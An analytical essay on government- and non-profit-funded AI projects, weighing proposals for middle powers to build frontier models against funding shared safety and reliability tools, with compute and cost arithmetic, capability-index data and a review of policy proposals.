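# Public-interest AI projects that aim to surpass the frontier or supply safety and reliability components: the case and the track record

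## What these projects are and how to tell whether they delivered

In a public-interest AI project, a government or non-profit organisation funds or runs an effort to build AI systems, or tools that make them safer, for a purpose other than profit. Governments have backed such efforts since at least 1982, when Japan began its Fifth Generation Computer project. They have returned to the idea in the 2020s, as a few companies in the United States and China pulled ahead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

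"Public-interest AI" has no settled legal meaning, so it helps to ask who pays for a project, who governs it and who may use what it makes. In the clearest cases the money is public or charitable, the governing body answers to somebody other than shareholders, and outsiders can use the results. Many projects fall short on one count. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. The EU, member countries and private partners would pay €30–35 billion over the first three years, and the member countries would have ultimate control. It is less clear who could use the results. The budget depends partly on income from licensing technology and renting out computing capacity, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive work, so taxpayers in member countries could not assume free access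 to everything the laboratory built.

Public debate often confuses four labels that describe different properties. "Government-backed" means that a government provides money, which may go to a company that keeps its model private. "Non-profit" is a legal form in which no owner may take the surplus, and such an organisation can run on donations with no government involvement. "Open" means that anyone can download and run the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and commercial companies also publish such models. "Sovereign" means that a state can run, change and replace a system without a foreigner's permission.

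Abecassis and colleagues give examples of the gaps between these. Meta released its Llama models openly, but the licence forbids most military uses, so a defence ministry that builds on Llama has an open model but incomplete sovereignty. In their comparison of national strategies, adopting open models reduces but does not end dependence on foreign suppliers. A "national champion", a state-supported domestic company, may still need substantial foreign ownership.

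### Two aims

Some projects try to surpass the frontier, the highest level of general capability that any AI system has reached at a given time. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, for example, is meant to push the most advanced systems further eventually, if not from the start. Other projects supply components: tools, tests, methods or verified software that other people use to make AI, or systems exposed to AI, more dependable. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built Inspect, a free software framework for testing models.

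Proposals often promise both to surpass the frontier and to supply safety and reliability components. Abecassis and colleagues, for example, want mid-sized countries to form a partnership that would reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. They also see unmet demand for reliable AI, which they think those countries are well placed to serve. The two goals may be compatible, but they should be assessed separately. Otherwise a project that misses the frontier, or whose tools nobody adopts, can claim success by citing its work toward the other goal, such as safety papers or a large model.

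### How developers train a large model

A large language model is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values. They feed in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), have the model predict each next token, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. This stage, called pre-training, covers trillions of tokens and produces a model that continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers tune the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and better attempts receive higher rewards, based on automatic checks or human ratings.

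Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backward from the error takes about twice as many, or 4, because the computer must both carry the error back through the layers and calculate each parameter's correction.

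Suppose a public laboratory wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. Then C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If one AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for the Nvidia H100, the run needs about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about 18 days on 10,000 chips. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for these models N counts only that part. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token takes roughly as much compute per token to pre-train as an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters.

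The 6ND formula covers one successful pre-training run. It leaves out failed experiments, salaries, reinforcement learning and the extra computing that newer models do when they answer a question. The Centre for Future Generations argues that reinforcement learning and answer-time techniques now drive much of the progress, and that this gives developers with less money an opening. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even without the rising cost of frontier runs, this shift is a reason to distrust a budget based on 6ND alone.

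### Where the frontier is, and how fast it moves

Compute measures what goes into a model. To compare what comes out, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve:

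expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − d)))

E is the model's general capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose E equals d should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful.

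| Date of release | Record holder | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The figures up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, which finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The November figure comes from Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data. Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which changes the scores of both older and recent models. Globaia's later edition has GPT-4 at 122. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166 on 23 October. Some of the jump to 174 may therefore come from refitting, but most of it is probably real.

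METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete unit, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who finish. It then runs each AI agent six times per task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the duration where the curve crosses 50%. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

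A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with that horizon can have a chance of success well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

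Globaia reports the latest reading as about 17 hours, for April 2026. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the last addition to its log dates from 8 May. So a project that claimed to pass the frontier in late 2026 could not prove it on this measure, because the tasks are too short.

Two years is a common length for a public research grant, and at 14 points a year the frontier rises by 28 points in that time. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon, so 28 points would mean between five and six doublings, or tasks about 50 times as long. Globaia's estimate from METR's data, a doubling time of 129 days, also implies about 50-fold growth in two years, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the conversion itself came from comparing the two measures. If a team won money in November 2024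 to match the best model then on Epoch's list, and did exactly that by November 2026, it would have ended up more than 30 points behind the frontier.

The pace may now be quicker. Globaia also summarises a November 2026 METR assessment of Anthropic, in which the company's models gained about 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. These figures cover only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Including other companies' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

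A public model also competes with free ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in Epoch AI's table in July 2026, about four months after a closed model first passed that level. The true gap may be wider, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to benchmarks. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimate the gap at six to seven months. On either figure, a public model two years behind the frontier would be well over a year behind a model that anyone can download for free.

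High benchmark scores also don't establish that a model is useful. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They suggest that models do better on benchmarks than on this work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

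### Four steps for judging a project

The same four steps can serve for every project, whichever aim it has.

1. Money committed and money spent. An estimate, a political announcement, a signed contract and a paid invoice are four different things, and press coverage tends to report whichever is largest. The €30–35 billion for a European laboratory is a think tank's estimate. Private announcements deserve the same care: the Centre for Future Generations pointed out that Stargate, a data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners, had announced $100 billion of investment before it had secured the funding.

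2. Output produced. This means something that an outsider can inspect, such as model weights, working code, a machine-checked proof or a published experiment. Plans and strategy papers do not count. Nor do computers, unless the project's purpose was to provide them.

3. Performance against the project's own stated target. The target has to predate the result. If the target is the frontier, the assessor also has to ask which date's frontier the project meant, for the reasons above. The ECI suits projects that aim at general capability and can mislead about others: Epoch AI notes that a specialised model may score low on the index while being very good in its field, and a software-testing tool has no score at all. A component project should face measures that fit its promise, for example how many attacks a safeguard stops.

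4. Use by others, and additionality. Use means that people outside the project rely on the output for work they care about. Additionality is the part of the result that would not have happened without the public project.

Additionality is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. For example, METR (2026) moved its time-horizon measurements from Vivaria, a tool it had built in 2023, to the UK institute's Inspect. This is strong evidence of use, since a specialist organisation replaced its own software with a government's. But METR could already run such tests, and its new estimates, which also drew on a larger set of tasks, mostly fell within the ranges of the old ones. Inspect therefore added only its advantage over Vivaria, perhaps in shared upkeep, and not the whole value of METR's measurements. Similarly, a public model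 would be compared with the best free model available on the day of its release. A fair estimate would also subtract what the project's staff would have achieved in their previous jobs.

A launch is evidence for the first step at most. It shows that somebody has promised money, and perhaps that a team exists. The same is true of the selection of winners in a funding competition. Judges compare applications and track records, then forecast who is likely to succeed before the funded work has begun. Their forecast can be well informed, but a government that has just named ten winning teams does not yet have a model, a proof or users to show for it. If the deadline is two years away, it is too early to record either a success or a failure.

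Even the launch of a finished product does not show how well it performs. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks in the test, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

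## The case for trying to surpass the frontier, and the objections

Countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, sometimes called middle powers or bridge powers, have AI researchers, data and some computing capacity, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues make the most detailed argument that these countries should build frontier models anyway. They start from a dilemma. If a country runs its economy and government on American or Chinese AI, it becomes dependent, and the supplier or its government can copy its data, worsen the terms of trade, hold back the best systems or cut off the service. If it limits its use of foreign AI to avoid this, it falls behind other countries in productivity, science and military operations.

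The argument depends on four more premises: no other arrangement avoids the dilemma; middle powers have enough chips, researchers and data if they pool them; well-chosen technical bets can make up for a smaller scale; and the money still buys something useful if the project fails to reach the frontier.

### How strong the dilemma is

*Import Imperatives*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a frequent critic of middle-power frontier projects, separates three risks for a country that buys AI from abroad. None of his remedies requires the country to have its own frontier model. A supplier may raise its prices, so the buyer should keep the ability to switch. A supplier short of computing capacity may ration foreign customers, so the buyer should spread its contracts over several providers and places. A foreign government may also cut off access altogether,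 and for that case Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security uses and a weaker fallback model built by a close ally.

The danger of weakness depends on how much a lag of a few months matters. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that it could be decisive in winner-take-most markets, where a small lead in capability compounds. Leicht also expects small leads to matter, and points to high-frequency trading, where firms pay heavily for microseconds. On the other side, Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* compares Europe with nineteenth-century America and Germany, which were large enough to profit from technology invented in Britain. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also see adoption as the race that middle powers can win. Abecassis and colleagues don't estimate what a six-month lag would cost an economy, although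 much of their case depends on that number.

The events of 2026 bear more directly on dependence, and are good evidence that an ally can lose access suddenly for reasons unrelated to anything it did. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the US government shut down Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, in June for domestic cybersecurity reasons. It used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why* also describes a decision to block foreign access to advanced models.

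The episode is weaker evidence for building a rival. In Leicht's account, Washington barely considered the effect on allies, so the episode doesn't show that it would use access to extract concessions. One shutdown is also little evidence of how long a cut-off would last or how much damage it would do. Most importantly, a middle-power laboratory would be vulnerable to the same kind of cut-off. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that computing power in practice means American-produced chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The United States Studies Centre concluded from the same decision that Australia should instead try to influence how Washington shares its models.

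### Whether a partnership is the only way out

Abecassis and colleagues compare four options. Importing closed models is cheap at first but leaves the buyer several months behind the frontier and exposed to restrictions. Open models cost little but lag further behind. National champions duplicate one another's infrastructure and still trail the frontier. Only a multinational partnership does well on all three of competitiveness, sovereignty and cost.

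The comparison is less neutral than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues adapted it from *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Public AI Network. They added a row for their own plan and left out the brief's rows for national AI laboratories and for research consortia, including proposals for a "CERN for AI". The brief rates both kinds of organisation as uncompetitive with frontier companies. They therefore judge the three existing options on their record, but the proposed partnership on what they expect it to achieve.

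The four options are also not the only ones. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggest that a country could specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends binding joint procurement, which would guarantee customers for suppliers in these countries. A government could combine several of these approaches, and some would cost far less than a frontier laboratory.

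### Three designs for a joint project

Tan and colleagues want middle powers to merge their existing efforts into a "Public AI Company", modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments backed to compete with Boeing. Their main complaint is that public AI produces research nobody uses, so the company would begin with existing open models and build demand for them. They say a $2 billion frontier model is not the first step, and estimate that ten people could produce a first version in three months with about $150,000 of computing time. Later, the company would pre-train frontier models centrally, and national bodies would adapt and run them, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, put more weight on this later stage and describe a laboratory dedicated to pre-training open base models.

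The aircraft analogy has limits, several of which Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Governments could guarantee orders for aircraft because airlines were few and often state-owned, whereas AI has hundreds of millions of users. Aircraft designs also lasted for decades, but AI companies release new models every few months, and some make them free to download.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership with allied countries and the big AI and chip companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive access in tiers. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the US government would make the final decisions after consulting the other members. A pilot project would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model and expand only if that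 went well.

| | Abecassis and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Middle powers | Middle powers, starting with two to four laboratories | The US, its allies and large companies |
| Who decides | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states | Managers with commercial freedom | Mainly the US government |
| First product | Frontier models with general capabilities | Services based on existing open models | One frontier model from a pilot run |
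| Answer to the leaders' scale | Pool resources and bet on new methods | Find users first, then pool pre-training | Match it and exceed it |

The deepest disagreement is over whether more computing power will keep producing better models. Belfield assumes it will, and accepts that his proposal loses much of its point if it doesn't. Abecassis and colleagues need that assumption to be at least partly wrong. Belfield also considers an allied project without the United States that could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers. He calls it second-best, partly because the East Asian members rely on American military protection. He thinks its main value is as a threat that would persuade Washington to include its allies.

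### Whether the pooled resources are enough

Pooling makes economic sense because a model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or ten, although the cost of running it rises with the number of users. But if the six G7 countries other than the United States had pooled all their computing power in October 2025, they would have had only about 7% of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues put the six countries' combined computing power at the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States.

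The plan therefore relies on computers that governments have yet to build, notably five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. At the H100 speed from the earlier worked example, 100,000 chips running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer chips would perform more. The H100 figure is roughly 17 times the training compute Belfield gives for GPT-4, the frontier model of 2023, but only about 1/290 of the 10²⁹ operations he thinks a frontier run could reach by 2030.

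Spreading a training run over several countries also slows it down. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. If the same penalty applied to large models, two equal sites working together would be about as fast as one alone. Methods may have improved since, but the safer plan is to put most of the chips in one place, which requires members to agree on a host country.

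Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has spent 15 years at Google in California, so it measures how many people a partnership might try to recruit, not how many would come. Good pay and ample computing power would help. Leicht thinks leading researchers would not join a continuation of Europe's existing AI companies, which many of these researchers regard as failures.

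The argument for sharing the cost of data is modest and fairly convincing. Most training text is public, and the expensive part is paying experts to write and check examples. Members could split that cost, which would save them money but would not give them anything a rich company could not also buy.

### What staying at the frontier costs

Abecassis and colleagues put a leading training run at $480 million in 2025. The figure is an estimate for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and covers hardware and electricity but not salaries. They assume that the cost grows 2.4 times a year, as it did between 2016 and 2024:

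cost in year t = $480 million × 2.4^(t − 2025)

Suppose a partnership sets aside $1.5 billion for each run.

| Year | Cost of a leading run | Share that $1.5 billion covers | Cost of a leading cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.15 billion | 130% | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | 54% | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | 23% | $20.6 billion |

The budget comfortably covers a run in 2026 but little more than half of one a year later. If the growth is smooth, the cost rises from $1.15 billion to more than $1.5 billion in less than four months. Negotiations among governments can easily take longer than that. Each six months of delay multiplies the cost by the square root of 2.4, or about 1.55.

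These projections are rough and may well be too low. Epoch AI, which supplied some of the data, warned that the method has significant limitations. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, and if he was right, $1.5 billion would never have been enough. A company may also carry out several such projects a year.

Company spending is a better guide to the full cost. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. In June 2026 Leicht assumed that a middle-power project would need roughly the computing capacity that one major American laboratory had already scheduled. He put that at about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts and costing $275–300 billion over four years. That is around $70 billion a year, nearly 50 times the $1.5 billion budget, although the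 hardware would serve many runs. He put the whole project at $500 billion, including $25 billion to buy about half of the middle powers' existing AI sector.

Leicht says his numbers might be off by a lot, but even a project at half his price would cost several times as much as the think-tank proposal for a European laboratory, which is €30–35 billion over three years. Money also doesn't guarantee success. Leicht notes that xAI had begun renting computing capacity to Anthropic, and that Meta's AI laboratory was still struggling.

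Reed, summarising an interview with Leicht for the podcast 80,000 Hours, presents him as an advocate of building, but Leicht is more guarded in his essay. He invites readers to take the plan either as a serious proposal or as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he still ranks access deals and bargaining power first. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because Washington could pressure each of them separately. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replies that a coalition using its hold on parts of the chip supply chain to demand access would face the same problem but cost much less. If governments can hold such a coalition together, they should probably try demanding access first, because it is cheaper.

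### Whether a different method can replace scale

Leapfrogging means trying to pass the leaders by a different technical route without first matching their scale. Abecassis and colleagues argue that further progress, for example in reasoning, may need new algorithms, and that a partnership without quarterly targets could look for them. They propose many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge takes a similar approach.

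Their examples of success with less money are DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, whose models they describe as below the frontier but comparable to it. These examples support the claim that a clever team can follow the frontier cheaply, but they aren't evidence that such a team can overtake it. Leicht points out that DeepSeek's low published costs can also be misleading, because they cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

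Leicht has three further reasons for doubt. Searching for a new method takes many experiments, so it also favors whoever has the most computing power. A successful method would probably need large infrastructure before it mattered strategically. And the leading companies have repeatedly introduced new approaches themselves, so they are not committed to a single one. He still regards such bets as reasonable long shots in a wider portfolio.

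A public project would also have to keep its lead after a discovery. If it published the method, companies with far more chips could apply it at once. If it kept the method secret, as frontier companies do, it would give up some of the openness that justified public funding. Leapfrogging therefore works best when the advantage is hard to copy, for instance because it depends on unusual data or hardware. Abecassis and colleagues do not identify a method that would be hard to copy.

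### The cheaper alternative: following

Fast-following means copying or adapting frontier advances some months after the leaders make them. Its appeal depends on the length of the lag, which Abecassis and colleagues put at more than six months in one place and three in another. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by about four months on general capability and six to seven in cybersecurity. A country can use such a model and pay only to run it. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues on similar grounds for shared open systems, since it is neither practical nor desirable for each country to own every layer.

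Abecassis and colleagues give four replies. The first is the licence problem already seen with Meta's Llama, but that is a reason to choose or build a model with a better licence, not to reach the frontier.

Their second reply, and their strongest, is that governments will stop companies from releasing the weights of models that could help attackers. Such a ban would widen the lag just when frontier models became most valuable. The restrictions of June 2026 make this more plausible, though China's Moonshot was still publishing near-frontier weights the following month. Leicht also warns against counting on Chinese companies to keep releasing weights, and adds that newer open models need a lot of computing power just to run.

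They also expect the leaders' advantage to grow, because profits from one model pay for the next. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* disputes this with the example of EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner. Its engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but the company had spent all its income from the invention on staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing. Corporate customers also usually forbid AI companies to train on their data, which removes one way for a lead to grow.

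Finally, following the frontier is also getting more expensive. If a follower could copy a leading run for 10% of its cost, it would pay about $115 million in 2026 and $660 million in 2028 on the projections above. Leicht worries that most of the revenue will go to the companies at the front while followers' costs keep growing. He would support a follower only while it stays affordable, and would not force ministries or firms to use it. Following still looks like better value than competing at the frontier for most purposes, provided that somebody keeps releasing good models.

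### What remains if the project misses

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership that fell short would still leave trained researchers, datasets, computers, more capable public services and perhaps commercial spin-offs. Those benefits are plausible, but governments can buy most of them directly, without paying for frontier training runs. Abecassis and colleagues also concede that only frontier-competitive models would reduce dependency and weakness, so the by-products would offset some of the loss from a failed attempt but would not achieve its original purpose.

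Leicht also thinks a sub-frontier project is especially dangerous politically because it fails slowly. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million hear that progress is good, wait another year, and put off the import agreements they need. Tan and colleagues would guard against this with clear milestones and a plan for closing the company if it doesn't deliver.

### Another runner in the race

Another objection is that one more frontier developer would push the others to hurry and cut corners on safety. Belfield raises this against national projects, which rival states may see as a threat and answer with their own. He argues that a developer with a clear lead can take the time to test carefully. By that logic, a middle-power laboratory that caught up would do harm by shrinking the leaders' margin.

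Belfield's own plan tries to reduce the number of competitors. If the pilot succeeded, chip makers would sell their most advanced products to the partnership first, and private projects would gradually join it. Perhaps four Western frontier projects would become one. Belfield admits that this concentrates power and could stifle different approaches. Abecassis and colleagues respond differently to the worry about a race. They argue that a partnership without shareholders could attract researchers by being responsible, and that rivals would have to improve to compete for those researchers. They give no example of this happening.

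How much the objection matters depends on how well the project does. Frontier developers will not hurry because of a model that is well over a year behind. A project that stays close behind the frontier and publishes its weights poses a separate problem. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a reliable four-month lag would give American defenders four months to prepare before everybody, including terrorists, had the same capability. But open-weight companies already impose roughly that deadline, so a public project would change little unless those companies stopped releasing their weights.

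### Slow governments

Tan and colleagues provide much of the evidence against their own side, citing political interference in Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project, and delays to the ITER fusion reactor and the Galileo satellites. To avoid such problems, they would start with a few laboratories and refuse permanent national quotas. Belfield notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overruns. He also expects other buyers to have ordered the current generation of chips by the time governments agree.

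Governments can act quickly in an emergency. Leicht cites Germany, which built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. Engineers also know how to build data centres, so a determined coalition might build those quickly too. Frontier research is harder to plan, because the frontier keeps advancing while a project is under way.

### Sovereignty and safety

Sovereignty over an AI system does not ensure its safety. A government could have full control of a model that gives dangerous help to its own users. Belfield assesses such properties separately when he compares private, national and allied projects. He judges that a national project would protect its model best against theft, but would be the most likely to provoke conflict and the most open to misuse by those in power.

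The two goals can also conflict. Open weights are good for sovereignty because no foreign government can take back a model that a country has downloaded, but this also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether members would license their models, run them centrally or publish them. Strong protection against spies would require intrusive vetting and closed workplaces, which Belfield expects to slow research and put off recruits. That would hurt a partnership whose main hope is to attract scientists from abroad.

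The best reply is that some customers, such as hospitals, banks and ministries, want both control over their tools and confidence that the tools work. Abecassis and colleagues hope to serve this unmet demand, but better tests and safeguards around existing models may be enough to meet it without a new frontier model.

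## The case for supplying safety and reliability components, and the objections

A government that decides against building a frontier model can still fund tests and safeguards that work with models built by others. A grant for one tool might be one or two million dollars, while a leading training run costs hundreds of millions. But the likely users include some of the richest companies in the world, so it isn't obvious why taxpayers should pay.

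### Why a useful tool may go unbuilt

The usual answer is that many of these tools, such as a published method for detecting sabotaged training data, are public goods. One developer's use leaves no less for others, and the maker can't easily exclude people who haven't paid.

Suppose a tool costs 10 to build and is worth 3 to each of six developers. No developer would build it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 3. Together, though, the six would gain 18, which is 8 more than the tool costs. A government that spends 10 to build the tool and gives it away creates that surplus.

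The developers could also share the cost. Four of them could pay 2.5 each and still gain slightly, but each would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, so the talks may stall.

The argument fails if one developer gains enough to build the tool itself. If the tool is worth 12 to the largest company, it will build the tool without help. If it then keeps the tool secret, the government should consider paying it to publish before paying someone else to build a second one. The argument also fails if a software firm can charge for access, since six customers paying 2 each would cover the cost. And it fails if too few developers use the tool. With three users the tool is worth 9, less than it cost. Because research can fail, even a project whose result all six developers would use needs a better than 56% chance of success (10 divided by 18) to be worth funding.

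These sums cover only the six developers. If a faulty system injures a patient or cuts off a town's electricity, much of the harm falls on people who never chose the product. That strengthens the case for public funding, although a government could also make the companies liable for the damage and let them decide what to build.

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, Kraprayoon (2025) tries to identify the safety and security work that companies will neglect. He expects them to fix failures that customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. He doubts that they will do enough basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities, or spend years protecting data centres against foreign states. He also expects neglect where many AI agents from different companies interact,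 because nobody knows who would be liable for any harm.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A separate argument for public funding is about timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But governments have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over which comes first. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, for example, this would mean speeding up vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

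Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for research funders. They recommend it as one way to generate options, which a funder should then weigh more broadly. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* uses examples to distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the source of the danger. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. In AI, a method that makes a model ask for help when it is unsure would be a safety technology. Software without exploitable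 flaws is a defensive technology because it protects a hospital, for example, from an AI-assisted attacker whatever model the attacker uses. A less dangerous kind of AI system would be a substitute.

Sandberg thinks the approach works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and it improves something that already exists. Neglected and unglamorous subjects are good candidates, because a small amount of money achieves more there. The approach also needs only one willing funder, whereas a ban needs nearly everyone to cooperate.

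The weak point is that it's hard to forecast how a technology will be used. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. General-purpose technologies such as AI are especially hard to judge. Bostrom himself put superintelligence on his list of technologies to hurry, because it might help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Sandberg finds that AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, now want safety methods to advance faster than capabilities. People who accept the same principle can therefore disagree about what to fund.

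### Reliability as an unmet need

Supporters also argue on commercial grounds that hospitals, infrastructure operators and armed forces would use more AI if they could depend on it. These users might hesitate because small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. A marketing department can tolerate the lower figure because somebody will check the copy, but a hospital pharmacy or a power-grid operator may not be able to correct an error before it causes harm.

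The demand for safety and reliability components is best documented in defence. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, adds that military systems must meet strict certification standards, work with old equipment and sometimes act faster than a person can supervise. DARPA says industry neglects these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff.

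The evidence is thinner for civilian uses. Kraprayoon mentions medical diagnosis and cites a poll in which 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, but this doesn't show how many hospitals have rejected products as unreliable or what they would pay for more reliable ones.

This claim is also in some tension with the public-good argument. If hospitals and banks would pay well for reliability, companies have a reason to supply it. Kraprayoon argues both that much of the research brings little immediate return and that companies need it to reach regulated industries. Both can be true of different components. A company can sell a more reliable medical model, but it has less reason to pay for a test that lets a hospital compare that model with a competitor's, and buyers may not trust a test that the seller designed. The case for public money is therefore stronger for shared tests and basic methods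 than for making one company's product more dependable.

### A proposal for the US government

Kraprayoon's memo, published in June 2025, recommends three kinds of research: understanding and testing models' abilities, securing AI hardware and data centres, and making AI agents safe when they act on their own or interact with other agents. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would jointly lead a consortium to carry out the research. In the version of the memo that lists the members' duties, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government pay for staff and set the direction, companies provide models, computing credits and engineers, and universities supply researchers and facilities. Companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, which the government could also use for its own purposes.

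The funding method would vary with the maturity of the technology. Small, quick grants would suit early ideas. For a product with a clear specification, the government could make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy the product if somebody builds it. A fellowship would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. It would also hire researchers for fixed terms to award the quick grants.

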